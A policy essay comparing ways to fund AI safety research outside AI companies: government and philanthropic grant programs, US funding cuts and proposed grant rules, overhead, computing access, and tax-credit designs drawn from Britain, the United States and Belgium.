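An AI company might report that a new safeguard blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and an outside group might repeat the test with differently worded requests and find that it blocks only 60%. The company's own staff could have found this too, but the company would have decided whether to publish it. Companies pay people to attack their models before release, but they have less reason to pay for a public check of results they have already announced.

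A grant lets an outside group do safety research and publish it without asking an employer to accept bad news about the employer's own product. This is probably the best reason to fund some of this research outside companies, even if companies have more money and expertise.

But funders have to want replications. The Challenge Fund aims to support "novel, cutting-edge research projects", and a careful repetition of someone else's experiment may not look novel. A funder that values replication would need to ask for it explicitly.

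Some grants are also partly funded by companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic all support the Alignment Project, alongside governments and philanthropists, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total of more than £27 million. A shared fund is better than a direct payment from the company whose model a researcher is testing, but a group that hopes for a second grant might still hesitate to embarrass one of the fund's largest donors.

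### From the call to the final report

A grant usually starts with a call for proposals, in which the funder describes the research it wants and who can apply. The Challenge Fund, which the AISI launched in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in the UK and abroad. Applicants first submit a statement of eligibility and a short expression of interest, and the AISI chooses a shortlist within two to four weeks. Shortlisted teams then spend about two weeks developing a full application with help from someone at the AISI. The AISI makes a decision within four weeks. If everyone keeps to this timetable, the process takes eight to ten weeks, plus the time to sign an agreement.

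The AISI asks for research that would not happen without the grant. Applicants can exaggerate their need for the grant, but a company that claims a tax credit does not have to say whether it would have done the research anyway.

AI Forge has more steps. Riverside Research, which administers the program, sends the call to member universities. Each university can submit one five-page abstract, along with several forms, the researchers' CVs and a letter of endorsement. A governing council invites some of the teams to a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners, and Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each university. The subcontract is legally different from an ordinary grant, but it also pays chosen researchers for stated work. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

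Recipients also have to account for the money as they spend it. Researchers with a Challenge Fund grant must report on agreed milestones before each payment and attend regular progress meetings. US rules could become more demanding. A May 2026 White House proposal would require institutions to submit a line-by-line justification each time they draw on a grant, according to *White House Proposal Signals Major Shift for U.S. Research Enterprise* by ACE, an association of American colleges.

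### Programs in late 2026

The Alignment Project is the largest recent public program specifically for this research. Its first round gave more than 60 projects in eight countries an average of about £450,000 each. The AISI expected to reopen applications in the summer of 2026, but it now says a similar program is unlikely this year. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

The NSF has archived its own 2023 call for safety research, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and the grant directory Granted AI found no sign of an open round. The NSF now supports the field most directly through AI Forge, which it runs with DARPA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its initial request for information from universities. The first round of applications has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the program's website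 lists no active projects yet. Granted AI also lists a broader NSF program on security and trust that nonprofit research organizations can apply to.

In 2025, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, announced a large call for technical safety research. *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals both from experts and from people who had barely thought about the subject. The funder's technical safety team continues to review proposals and draft future calls, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, from MATS, a program that trains safety researchers. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, held its own call in 2026 (*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI*).

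| Program | Money offered | Who can apply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million in the first round, £50,000 to £1 million per project | Researchers worldwide, in many fields | Closed, with no similar round likely in 2026 |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Teams led by a US university or military academy | First round closed, new calls expected about every six months |
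| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | About $40 million over five months, from small sums for model use to seed funding for new organizations | Experts and newcomers | Team still reviewing proposals and drafting future calls |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above, for one to three years | Individuals, teams and institutions worldwide | Closed in May 2026 |

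### Slow decisions and wasted applications

A company that expects a tax credit can start its research immediately, but a university that needs a grant has to wait for a call for proposals and then for a decision. The first round of the Alignment Project closed on September 10, 2025, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. News of the 60 funded projects appeared about five months later, in February 2026. An AI company can replace a model in that time, so a proposal to test a particular system may be out of date before the money arrives.

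Applications also take up researchers' time. Suppose 100 teams each spend three weeks of one person's time on a proposal, and the funder chooses ten. The teams have spent 300 weeks, or nearly six years of work, and 270 of those weeks went into proposals that failed.

Funders can reduce this waste by asking for less at the start. If 100 teams each spent one day on a short statement and the funder invited only 20 to write a full proposal, the total time would fall to about 80 weeks. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call began with a 300-word expression of interest, according to Granted AI.

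A faster process would not fix every problem with how funders choose. Loren DeJonge Schulman and Kate Kohn write in *This Proposed Rule Could Change American Science Forever* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that federal funding favors institutions that are already large and well connected, and that its review process is slow and risk-averse. AI Forge's limit of one proposal per university should spread the money more widely, but a university with several strong safety groups can put forward only one of them each time.

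One advantage of grants over tax credits is that someone considers whether the research is worth doing before the public pays for it. Speed may matter more for a new test of a model that will be obsolete in six months. For theory or a three-year study, expert review seems worth a few months of delay.

### Dependence on a few funders

With so few large programs, one funder's change of plans can leave many researchers without money. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving, a funder in a neighboring field, announced that it was closing its Forecasting Fund, less than three weeks after it stopped accepting applications for research on AI and forecasting. It would still consider the proposals but expected to fund fewer projects than planned, according to its *Request for Proposals*. Researchers who had counted on a second round of the Alignment Project in 2026 were similarly disappointed.

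There are also fewer independent funders than programs. Schmidt Sciences has its own call and also supports the Alignment Project, so a group with money from both is less protected than it appears.

Safety researchers inside a company also depend on a single funder, which can disband their team, as OpenAI did. Outside researchers can at least apply to other funders. Longer grants would give them more time to apply, and tax relief for donors might bring in new funders.

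### Cuts and political control in the United States

Federal grants depend on money that Congress approves every year, while the research credit is permanent. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF, less than half of its previous budget. Congress gave it $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*.

*Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators want to cut the NSF's 2027 budget by 20%, to about $7 billion, while Senate appropriators propose a modest increase. The Senate figure is $8.8 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The current temporary funding law runs out on December 11.

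Even money that Congress has approved may not reach researchers. By mid-September 2026, the NSF had awarded 6,200 grants that fiscal year, compared with 8,600 by the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. Its total commitments had fallen from $8.1 billion to $6.3 billion, according to Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026). The New York Times then reported that the agency had withheld $1.4 billion intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds*, 2026). The NSF did not have to return unspent money to the Treasury that year, so some of it may reach researchers later.

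The NSF has also moved money away from its six traditional research divisions. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that they received 16% less in 2026 than in 2024, although the NSF's research account was the same size in both years. Some of that money went to a newer division for technology and partnerships, which by law gives a large share of its budget to small businesses. This may help companies that sell safety tools, but it leaves less for university research.

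The White House's May 2026 proposal would also give the administration more control over individual grants. Senior political appointees would check that new grants "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. An agency could end a grant whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

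Some safety research might do well under such a rule, since the White House's AI Action Plan calls for work on interpretability, control and robustness. A project that criticized a policy or product the administration favored would be at greater risk. And a university may be reluctant to hire someone for three years if an official can cancel the grant after one.

The White House rule on grants is not yet in force. It drew at least 164,000 comments, and Congress barred the White House from carrying it out before mid-December. More than 100 organizations said in a letter that several agencies have tried to adopt parts of it anyway (Knott, 2026, *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*). The NSF later dropped its plan to make grants easier to cancel (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*). Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations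 Committee, wants to extend the ban on carrying out the rule, and Senate Democrats plan to push for the same (Quinn, 2026, *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule*).

One advantage of a tax credit over a grant is that if a company meets the legal conditions, an official cannot refuse the credit because the research does not fit the president's priorities. Foundations and foreign governments can protect some American researchers from federal cuts, but their programs are much smaller than the NSF. Each program in the table amounts to tens of millions of dollars, while the NSF withheld $1.4 billion in a single year.

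### The dispute over overhead

Research projects share buildings, computer networks and administrative staff. Federal grants cover these indirect costs, or overhead, as a percentage of a project's direct costs. At a rate of 50%, a university that spends $1 million directly on a project can receive up to another $500,000. According to *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026), some universities have negotiated rates of 60% or more, and any university can use a minimum rate of 15%.

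Critics see high overhead rates as a sign that too little of the money goes to research. AI Forge's $1.5 million limit, for example, includes overhead. If the rate applies to all direct costs, a university with a 50% rate would have $1 million for the research itself, while one with a 15% rate would have about $1.3 million.

In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the NSF and two other agencies tried to cap overhead at 15%. Courts blocked the caps, and Congress kept the existing system for 2026. The White House's new proposal would keep the negotiated rates but favor institutions with lower rates when applications are otherwise equal. It would also require an agency's advance approval for grants to cover some costs, such as journal subscriptions and publication fees.

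Cutting the overhead rate from 50% to 15% on $1 million of direct costs would take $350,000 from a university without making its laboratories cheaper to run. The university would have to find the money elsewhere or do less research. Some overhead is surely wasteful, but a grant that covers overhead fairly is more useful to a university than the research credit, which ignores it.

### Computing time and model access

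None of these grants, not even the largest Alignment Project award of £1 million, could cover more than a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model like those of the leading AI companies. Some dangerous behavior may appear only in the most capable systems, so outside researchers could miss it if they can afford to study only smaller ones.

Much safety research does not need a new model. A theorist mainly needs a salary, and a group that checks a company's published results needs access to an existing model. The harder cases are experiments that run a large model millions of times or train many versions of a smaller one. For those, a funder may do more good by providing computing time than by giving more money.

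The Alignment Project planned to offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, DIGIT reported. That is five times its largest cash grant. AI Forge also funds computing separately. Universities estimate how much computing they need, and the program sets no fixed maximum per project and does not count the cost toward the $1.5 million limit. Teams can therefore propose expensive experiments without giving up money for researchers' salaries.

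Donated computing time can be good value if a cloud company has spare capacity, because providing it may cost the company less than its usual price. But an institute cannot pay wages with computing credits, and £5 million of them would achieve nothing without researchers. The institute also could not move the credits to another provider if its plans changed.

Some research needs a company's permission as well as funding. A researcher who wants to understand why a model gives false answers may need to examine its internal calculations, but a company that keeps its model private usually sells only the ability to send it questions. More grant money would not help unless the company agreed to give the researcher that access. Testing a model before its release, when there may still be time to fix any problems, also requires the company's agreement.

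A company that grants access can also withdraw it, perhaps after an unwelcome result. Governments are in a better position to bargain for access. The AISI says its own staff have priority access to leading models, although this does not automatically extend to the researchers it funds. If Congress created a tax credit for AI companies, it could require companies that claim the credit to give qualified outside researchers access to their models and let them publish what they find.

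## Paying credits to organizations that owe no tax

A government can pay a tax credit in cash to an organization that owes no tax. Universities and nonprofits arguably miss out on research credits because of how legislators wrote the rules, which they could change. Britain paid a research credit to universities for about two years. The United States pays energy credits to charities, and Belgium has subsidized university researchers through the tax system since 2003.

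The designs can be compared by what each would pay a university group of seven AI safety researchers whose salaries total $1 million a year.

### The British credit that universities claimed

Large British companies used to get a "super-deduction", which let them deduct 130% of their research costs from their taxable income. It gave no immediate help to loss-making companies. In 2013 the government replaced it with the research and development expenditure credit, which a company could receive in cash even if it owed no corporation tax. The government wanted to make the benefit more visible and certain, according to *Corporation Tax* (2015), a policy note from HMRC, the British tax authority.

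A company did not always get the whole credit in cash. *CIRD89930*, a page of HMRC's manual, gives the example of a loss-making company that spends £10 million on research and earns a 10% credit of £1 million. HMRC first holds back 23%, the corporation tax rate in the example, which leaves £770,000. It then limits the payment to the payroll taxes on the company's research staff, which are £400,000. The company owes £200,000 of tax for another year, so HMRC uses half of the £400,000 to settle that bill and pays the company the remaining £200,000. The company can carry forward the amounts above these limits.

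By 2015 the credit was 11% and the corporation tax rate was 20%. The safety group's $1 million of salaries would have earned the university $110,000. HMRC would have held back $22,000 of that, which the university could have used only against future corporation tax that it would probably never owe. The university would have received the other $88,000, or 8.8% of the spending, the same net rate Tax Adviser calculated for companies. The payroll-tax limit would not have mattered, because the taxes on $1 million of salaries are much more than $88,000.

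Universities had not been able to claim the super-deduction, but the new rules did not exclude them, and some applied. Bob Rabone, the chief financial officer of the University of Sheffield, estimated that the credit was worth £3 million to £5 million a year to a typical research-intensive university. That would come to about £100 million a year for the 24 universities of the Russell Group (Jump, 2015, *Universities to lose lucrative R&D tax credit*, Times Higher Education).

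On July 8, 2015, the government announced that it would exclude universities and charities from the credit starting August 1, calling their eligibility an anomaly. HMRC explained that the government had never intended them to claim and that the credit should remain "well-targeted" at research by businesses. The new law, *R&D expenditure credits*, names higher education institutions and charities as ineligible and lets the Treasury add other types of organization.

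HMRC estimated that fewer than 50 universities and charities were claiming, and that excluding them would have no effect on the public finances. This is hard to reconcile with Rabone's £100 million. Perhaps official forecasts had never included payments to universities, so stopping them would have saved the government money without counting as a saving against the forecast.

John Hemming, who chaired the Charity Tax Group, asked why the government considered charities and universities less deserving than commercial researchers, and expected the change to cost the sector millions of pounds. Some of the group's members had already received significant sums, according to Charity Tax Group's *2015 Summer Budget* (2015). The government let them keep the money, and organizations could still claim for research they had paid for before August 1. Universities could claim for accounting years up to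 the end of July, according to KPMG's *Summer Budget 2015* (2015).

Neither side offered evidence on whether the credit had led universities to do more research, and two years was probably too short to find out. The government's argument about the scheme's purpose was fair for a credit meant to change business decisions, but it would not apply to a credit meant to produce more AI safety research, whoever does it.

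### What British universities can still claim

The 2015 exclusion covers research a university does for itself or as a subcontractor, but not spin-outs, the companies universities set up to commercialize their research. University trading subsidiaries can also claim the credit, which is now worth about 15% of eligible spending after tax, according to *R&D Tax Credits* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm HaysMac.

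If the safety group moved into a subsidiary that tested AI models for paying clients, the subsidiary might receive about $150,000 a year. But the research would have to relate to the subsidiary's trade, and HaysMac warns that "pure academic research" does not count. A mathematician trying to prove that a training method is safe would have little chance of qualifying. The subsidiary would therefore face the business test that excludes most university research from the American credit.

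### Elective pay in the United States

In 2022 Congress created a way to pay energy tax credits to organizations that owe no income tax. Under section 6417 of the tax code, a charity, private university, state university or city can choose "elective pay". The IRS then treats the credit as tax the organization has already paid, so a university that earns a $40,000 credit and owes no tax receives a $40,000 refund.

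The IRS's *Elective pay and transferability frequently asked questions* sets out the steps for elective pay. A university that installs solar panels must own them and have them in use before it claims the credit. It registers the panels with the IRS online and receives a registration number. It then files a tax return on time, even if it would not normally file one, and attaches the forms for the credit. It cannot add the claim on an amended return. The IRS can audit the claim and ask for the money back.

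Payment is slow. A university that started using solar panels in 2023 was not entitled to payment until its tax return was due, typically on May 15, 2024, and the IRS usually pays within 45 days of that date. On the same timetable, a credit for a researcher's January salary would arrive about 17 months later.

Elective pay covers only energy-related credits, and the July 2025 tax law repealed or began to phase out many of those, according to KPMG (2025). But the method would work for any credit. If Congress created a 25% credit for AI safety research and made it eligible for elective pay, the university would receive $250,000 for its safety group. Extending elective pay to the existing research credit would do little for the group, because of that credit's business tests.

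### Credits on top of grants

Grants already fund most university research, so a payable credit could pay for the same work twice. Elective pay has a rule against this for equipment and buildings. If a donor or agency gives money specifically for such a purchase, that money plus the credit cannot exceed the price.

In an IRS example, a school district buys a $400,000 electric bus that could earn a $40,000 credit. If a federal grant for the bus covers the full price, the credit falls to zero. If the grant covers $300,000, the district gets the full $40,000, because the grant and credit together are still less than the price.

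A safety credit could apply the same rule to salaries. Alternatively, it could follow the existing research credit and subtract the grant from the university's spending before calculating the credit. The choice makes a large difference to a group with substantial grants:

| Grant for the group's $1 million of salaries | 25% credit under the elective pay rule | 25% credit if the grant is subtracted first |
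|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $500,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 million | $0 | $0 |

With an $800,000 grant, the university would pay nothing toward its own safety research under the elective pay rule. If it had to subtract the grant first, it would still need to pay $150,000.

Funders could also avoid the elective pay limit, which applies only to money given for a specific purchase. If a foundation gave the university $1 million for general use, the university could claim the full $250,000. This might encourage more flexible funding, which researchers would welcome, but it would also raise the cost of the credit.

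### The employee retention credit

The government can also deliver a credit through payroll taxes, because exempt organizations have employees. Congress excluded them from the payroll version of the research credit but let them claim the employee retention credit, created in 2020 to help employers keep their staff during the pandemic. An employer subtracted the credit from its payroll taxes, and the IRS paid any excess in cash.

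In 2021 the credit was 70% of the first $10,000 that an employer paid each worker in a quarter, and most employers could claim it for three quarters. To qualify, an employer generally had to have lost much of its revenue or been forced by a government order to limit its operations.

If the seven safety researchers had worked for a small independent institute that qualified, it could have received $7,000 per researcher per quarter, or $147,000 over three quarters. Their university would probably have received nothing, because employers with more than 500 full-time workers could generally count only wages paid for time not worked, and the researchers would have kept working. That rule made sense for a policy meant to prevent layoffs, but a research credit would need to count wages paid for time worked.

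The retention credit also attracted many bad claims. Promoters persuaded employers to apply whether or not they qualified, and in September 2023 the IRS temporarily stopped processing new claims. According to KPMG, the July 2025 law barred the IRS from paying certain claims filed after January 31, 2024. A research credit would be open to similar abuse if employers could claim it with little evidence of what their staff had done.

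A payroll-tax credit for safety research could help a large university without a cash payment from the government. For a group of seven researchers with $1 million in total salaries, a 25% credit is $250,000, while the employer's Social Security tax on those salaries is only about $62,000. The university could still use the whole credit at once because it also owes this tax on thousands of other employees. An independent institute with only the seven researchers could use about $62,000 and would need the government to pay the rest in cash.

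### Belgium's wage-tax exemption for researchers

Belgian employers, like American ones, withhold income tax from their workers' pay and send it to the government. If the worker is an eligible researcher, the employer withholds the full amount but keeps 80% of it. The researcher still gets credit for all of the tax. Because the money comes from the researcher's income tax, an employer can benefit even if it owes no tax itself.

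Belgium designed its payroll tax exemption for universities and later extended it to companies. In 2000 a government advisory council argued that research assistants spent about half their time on doctorates and other research that did not directly benefit their employer, so half their salary should be tax-free. The council wanted universities to use the savings to hire more researchers or pay them better. The exemption began at 50% for universities in 2003, reached other public research bodies in 2004 and companies in 2005, and rose to 80% for everyone in 2013 (Spithoven and Phalet 2016, *The partial exemption from payroll tax for researchers*).

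By one estimate, the exemption makes a researcher about 20% cheaper to employ. If the university withheld 25% of the safety group's $1 million, or $250,000, it would send $50,000 to the government and keep $200,000. It would get this benefit every month, when it paid its staff.

The university could not spend the money on the research that had earned it. This condition is in the Belgian tax code (*Artikel 275³, WIB 92 (editie 2022)*, published by the Belgian science policy office, BELSPO, in 2022) and does not apply to companies. The university might use the $200,000 to hire another safety researcher for a new project, but it could equally spend it on chemistry.

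An independent safety institute would have more trouble qualifying. The exemption covers universities, university colleges, the national research funds and scientific institutions that the government has formally recognized. The science policy office forwards an institution's application to ministers if its staff spend at least half their time on research, but Spithoven and Phalet found that ministers had approved no new institutions since 2014. Even at a university, the exemption covers only research assistants and postdoctoral researchers, so a group led by several professors would receive less than $200,000.

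### Evidence from Belgium

The exemption has probably increased research by companies. In *Public support to business research and development in Belgium*, a study for Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau, Dumont (2022) found that companies that used the exemption spent more of their own money on research. Several other Belgian tax breaks had no such effect, and one seemed to pay for research that companies would have funded anyway. Public support became less effective as the total a company received increased.

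Dumont did not study universities, and his result may not apply to them. A company can keep the exemption as profit, so an increase in its research spending is informative. A university will almost certainly spend the money on something academic, but it could then spend less of its own budget on research. Spithoven and Phalet called for a thorough evaluation in 2016, partly because no one knew how much of the money went into additional research.

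The designs would pay the group quite different amounts:

| Design | Payment on $1 million of safety salaries | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| British credit, 2015 rules | $88,000 | Closed to universities since August 2015 |
| Elective pay with a new 25% safety credit | $250,000 | Less if a large grant pays the salaries |
| Employee retention credit, 2021 rules | Probably $0, or up to $147,000 at a small institute | Employer disrupted by the pandemic |
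| Belgian exemption, 2026 rules | $200,000 | Only for eligible researchers, and for use on other research |

### A grant without a selection committee

The main objection to all these designs is that a credit paid to an organization with no tax bill is a badly controlled grant. Jump said the British credit "functions more like a grant" than a tax break. The government pays a fixed share of whatever the organization spends, without choosing the research or deciding in advance how much to pay in total.

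A refundable credit for a university is a kind of grant, but so is a refundable credit for a company that is losing money. The British government paid such companies this way. Calling the payment a grant does not explain why a university should not get it. The objection is stronger on cost and quality.

Belgium shows how much costs can grow. Its researcher exemption cost €67 million in 2005 and €761 million in 2014. By 2024 it cost about €1.4 billion, according to Bervoet's 2025 article in the newspaper De Tijd, *Fiscus eist bijna dubbel zoveel belastingkortingen voor bedrijven terug*. Most of the increase came from adding companies, but the cost for universities and research funds more than tripled between 2005 and 2014, from €55 million to €175 million. The rise in the rate from 65% to 80% over that period accounts for only a small part of the growth.

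A safety credit would start from a much smaller base, but universities would have a reason to enlarge it. If 100 universities each described $5 million of computer science salaries as safety research, a 25% credit would cost $125 million a year without producing any new research.

Congress could limit the total amount of credits. One of the energy credits includes a bonus for solar and wind projects in low-income communities, and an organization must apply for a share of a fixed amount before it can claim the bonus. A safety credit with a $100 million limit could work the same way. But if universities applied for $200 million, someone would have to choose among them, as a grant committee does. Or the government could pay every applicant half, but then no university would know in advance what its credit was worth.

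A weak project would earn the same percentage as an excellent one. The credit would still be somewhat selective, because it would cover only part of the cost. With a 25% credit on a $1 million project, the university must find the other $750,000 from its own budget or from funders, who would want to know whether the research was any good. With the 2015 British credit, someone else had to pay more than 90% of the cost.

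This makes a payable credit better at enlarging groups that already have support than at starting new ones. A young institute with a good idea but no funder would receive nothing, because it would have no spending for the 25% credit to apply to. The partial protection also disappears if grants and credits together can cover the full cost, which is a good reason to subtract grants before calculating the credit.

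### Deciding what counts as safety research

For an energy credit, the IRS has to check whether solar panels exist, who owns them and when they came into use. A safety credit would require it to decide whether a study of how language models store facts is safety research or ordinary computer science, and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

Belgium avoids part of this problem because its exemption does not depend on the subject. A safety group qualifies the same way a chemistry group does, so no one has to define AI safety. But the government then pays for every field, so if safety were 1% of eligible research, 99% of the money would go to other fields.

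Even with this broader definition, Belgian officials disagree about who qualifies. The science policy office can give binding advice on whether a project counts as research, and the tax authority checks the claims. Belgium's Court of Audit found that the office's advice was inconsistent and often poorly explained, and that relations between the two agencies had deteriorated. *Wage Tax Incentives* (2024), a summary of the court's report by the law firm AKD, adds that the tax authority's ruling service has become reluctant to tell employers in advance whether they qualify.

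These disputes are expensive for employers that have already spent the money. Belgium reclaimed €58 million of research exemptions for 2024 from companies, research institutions and universities, and Bervoet reports a recent wave of audits at universities. Employers get the money monthly, but the audits come about two years later. If the safety group's university kept $200,000 a year for two years and then lost its case, it could owe $400,000 for work it had already finished. A large university could survive a bill that size, but a small institute might have to close.

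An American safety credit would need an expert body to certify the research before an organization claimed the credit, as the Food and Drug Administration does for orphan drugs. Certification would reduce the risk that the organization would have to repay the credit, but it would add a review much like the one that makes grants slow. The review could be simpler than a grant review, because officials would only have to decide whether a project was safety research, not rank it against others.

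### How reliable the money is

Spithoven and Phalet see clear advantages in tax relief. It is less work for research organizations than applying for subsidies, officials do not favor particular fields, and organizations can plan for the money.

But tax relief can also change quickly. British universities had just over three weeks' notice that they would lose their credit. In June 2026 Belgium passed a law reducing all its wage-tax exemptions from January 2027. According to Deloitte's *Important modification to wage withholding tax exemptions* (2026), employers will keep 97% of the usual amount in 2027, 93.35% in 2028 and 95.9% from 2029, and the government can adjust the percentage every year. The safety group's $200,000 would fall to $194,000 and then $186,700 before rising to $191,800. The new Belgian government has also promised to revise which university researchers qualify.

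The Belgian cut is small and applies to every employer that uses the exemptions, whereas a grant agency can cancel one group's entire project. A payable credit would give outside safety researchers some protection against such cancellations, as long as the officials who certify their work stay independent.

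## Giving credits to companies and donors who pay outside researchers

A tax-exempt institute has no tax bill for a credit to reduce, but a company that hires the institute often does. Giving the company a credit for what it pays the institute can support the institute's research without the institute claiming anything.

The US research credit already covers payments that companies make to outside researchers. For 2022, companies counted $72.8 billion of these payments toward the credit, about 12% of their qualified expenses, according to the IRS's *Corporation Income Tax Returns Line Item Estimates 2022* (2025). Commercial contractors probably received most of this, but the IRS does not publish a separate figure for universities and nonprofits.

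Giving the credit to the company also avoids the business tests that exclude most tax-exempt researchers. The company has a business and a product to improve, so the university it hires doesn't need to have either.

### How much of the payment counts

A company can normally count 65% of what it pays outsiders for qualified research. It can count 75% if it pays a "qualified research consortium", which is a tax-exempt organization that exists mainly to do scientific research and is not a private foundation. The consortium must do the work for at least two unrelated taxpayers. A single safety institute could qualify despite the name. If two unrelated AI companies jointly hired it to study how their models fail, each could count 75% of its payment rather than 65%.

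The ordinary rate of 65% applies to AI safety research at a university. Summaries of the law disagree about the rate for universities. A 2014 fact sheet from AAU, an association of leading research universities, gives it as 75%, while Guenther gives it as 100%. The official text of the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* gives universities a 100% rate only for energy research. Some copies, including PolicyRisk's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, leave out the words that set this limit.

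Suppose an AI company that uses the 14% formula has $1 million to spend on a safety project. If it spends the money on its own researchers' wages, its credit rises by $140,000 in the first year. If it pays a university, the credit rises by $91,000, and if it pays a qualifying consortium, by $105,000. In each case, the company loses half of the increase over the next three years as its base rises.

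AAU wants Congress to give university research the same benefit as in-house research. The gap is smaller than these rates suggest, though, because a contract payment can include costs that a company could not count if it did the work itself. In an example from the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a contractor spends $90 on labor, $20 on supplies and $90 on equipment and overhead, then adds a $100 fee. The customer counts 65% of the $300 total, or $195. If it had done the work itself at the same cost, it could have counted only the $110 of labor and supplies.

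The same applies to the $1 million safety project. If a quarter to a half of the in-house budget went to overhead, benefits and equipment, the first-year credit would be $70,000 to $105,000. The $91,000 credit for hiring a university falls within that range.

The research must still help develop or improve something in the paying company's business. Routine quality testing does not count, nor does research on a product after commercial production has begun. A university's work on a safeguard for the company's next model might therefore qualify, but testing a model already on sale might not. Research in the social sciences never qualifies, which rules out much AI governance work.

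Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), most larger claimants must also divide their research expenses, including contract payments, among named products, processes or other business components from the 2026 tax year. The breakdown must cover at least 80% of the total, or their 50 largest components. An AI company could easily assign the safeguard project to its next model, but would struggle to assign a general theory of how AI systems learn goals.

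### The separate credit for basic research

Another part of the research credit suits general theory much better. It covers basic research, which the statute defines as original investigation "not having a specific commercial objective". The mathematician trying to prove that a training method is safe could qualify, and the company would not have to connect the proof to a product. However, replicating someone else's experiment might not count as "original", and social science does not qualify here either.

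The company must be an ordinary corporation and pay in cash under a written agreement, so donated computing time does not count. It can pay a university or a nonprofit that exists mainly to do scientific research, as long as the nonprofit is not a private foundation. Certain organizations that pass money on to universities also qualify.

The credit is 20% of the company's basic research payments above a base. For a company that already existed in the early 1980s, the main part of the base is usually 1% of its average research expenses in the three years before 1984. If it spent an average of $1 billion a year on research then, it would have to pay more than $10 million for basic research today to earn anything at the 20% rate.

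The base also includes a "maintenance-of-effort" amount, meant to stop a company from relabeling its general donations to universities as research payments. If the company used to give universities $300,000 a year, after adjusting for inflation, and now gives $100,000, the $200,000 difference goes into the base.

A newer company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, has no research or donations from those years. For such companies, Congress set a minimum base equal to half of the current year's basic research payments. If one of them pays a university $1 million for basic safety research, its base is $500,000 and it earns a credit of 20% of the other $500,000, or $100,000.

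The company can still treat the $500,000 below the base as contract research. Counting 65% of it, the usual rate, under the 14% formula adds $45,500, for a total credit of $145,500. The IRS's form instructions let the company count 100% of this part when it pays a university, which would bring the total to $170,000, although the clause they cite sets that rate only for energy research.

The $100,000 also lasts, because this base depends on the current year's payments, not past ones. The $45,500, by contrast, shrinks by half over the next three years.

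| How a newer company spends $1 million | First-year credit | Total after the effect on the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| In-house research, if all of it qualifies | $140,000 | $70,000 |
| Contract research at a university | $91,000 | $45,500 |
| Contract research at a qualifying consortium | $105,000 | $52,500 |
| Basic research at a university | $145,500 | $122,750 |

The section 280C reduction takes 21% off each of these amounts. For a newer company that owes enough tax to use the credit, basic research at a university is by far the best deal of the four.

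### Why so few companies claim it

Companies hardly use the basic research credit. In 2022 they reported about $325 million in basic research payments, on roughly 680 of the 34,414 forms they filed for the research credit. Those payments were 0.05% of the $618 billion of qualified expenses on those forms. Basic research and energy consortium payments together produced about $91 million of credit at the 20% rate, compared with almost $42 billion for corporations' own research credits.

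Use of the credit has also lagged behind overall qualified research spending. Corporations reported roughly $281 million of basic research payments in 2005, according to Kim's IRS article *The Credit for Increasing Research Activities*. By 2022, those payments had grown by only 16% before adjusting for inflation, while total qualified expenses had grown to nearly five times their 2005 level.

The base is probably part of the reason. Guenther describes it as more complicated than the base for the regular credit, and an older company needs records from more than forty years ago. The base can also be very high. Companies reported bases for 2022 totaling about $761 million, more than twice their payments, so some must have paid far less than they needed to earn the 20% rate.

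In 2015 the House passed H.R. 880, which would have replaced the 1980s base with half of a company's average basic research payments over the previous three years, according to LegiStorm's *Research Tax Credit Current Law and Policy Issues*. The bill did not become law.

But the complicated base does not explain why newer companies use the credit so little, since their calculation is simple. A more basic problem is that the credit rewards companies for funding research with no specific commercial purpose, which few companies want to do. A safety credit that relies on companies to fund general research at universities would probably have the same problem.

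### The energy consortium as a model

In 2005, Congress created a simpler credit for companies that pay into a shared energy research organization. The credit is 20% of the full payment, rather than 20% of 65% or 75% of it, and gifts count too. A $1 million payment earns a $200,000 credit. The credit has no base, and the payment does not reduce the company's credit in later years.

To qualify, the consortium must receive money for energy research from at least five unrelated payers in a calendar year, and no payer can provide more than half of the total. It must operate mainly to do energy research in the public interest, and it cannot be a private foundation.

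Electric utilities were the first major users of the credit. In the last months of 2005, after it took effect, companies reported about $53 million of payments to energy consortia, including at least $42 million from utilities. Utilities share many technical problems, which makes it easier for them to split the cost of research.

AI companies also share some safety problems. If five of them each paid $1 million to a nonprofit safety consortium, it would have $5 million for research and the government would give up $1 million in tax. The consortium could then hire permanent staff and choose questions that no single company would pay to answer.

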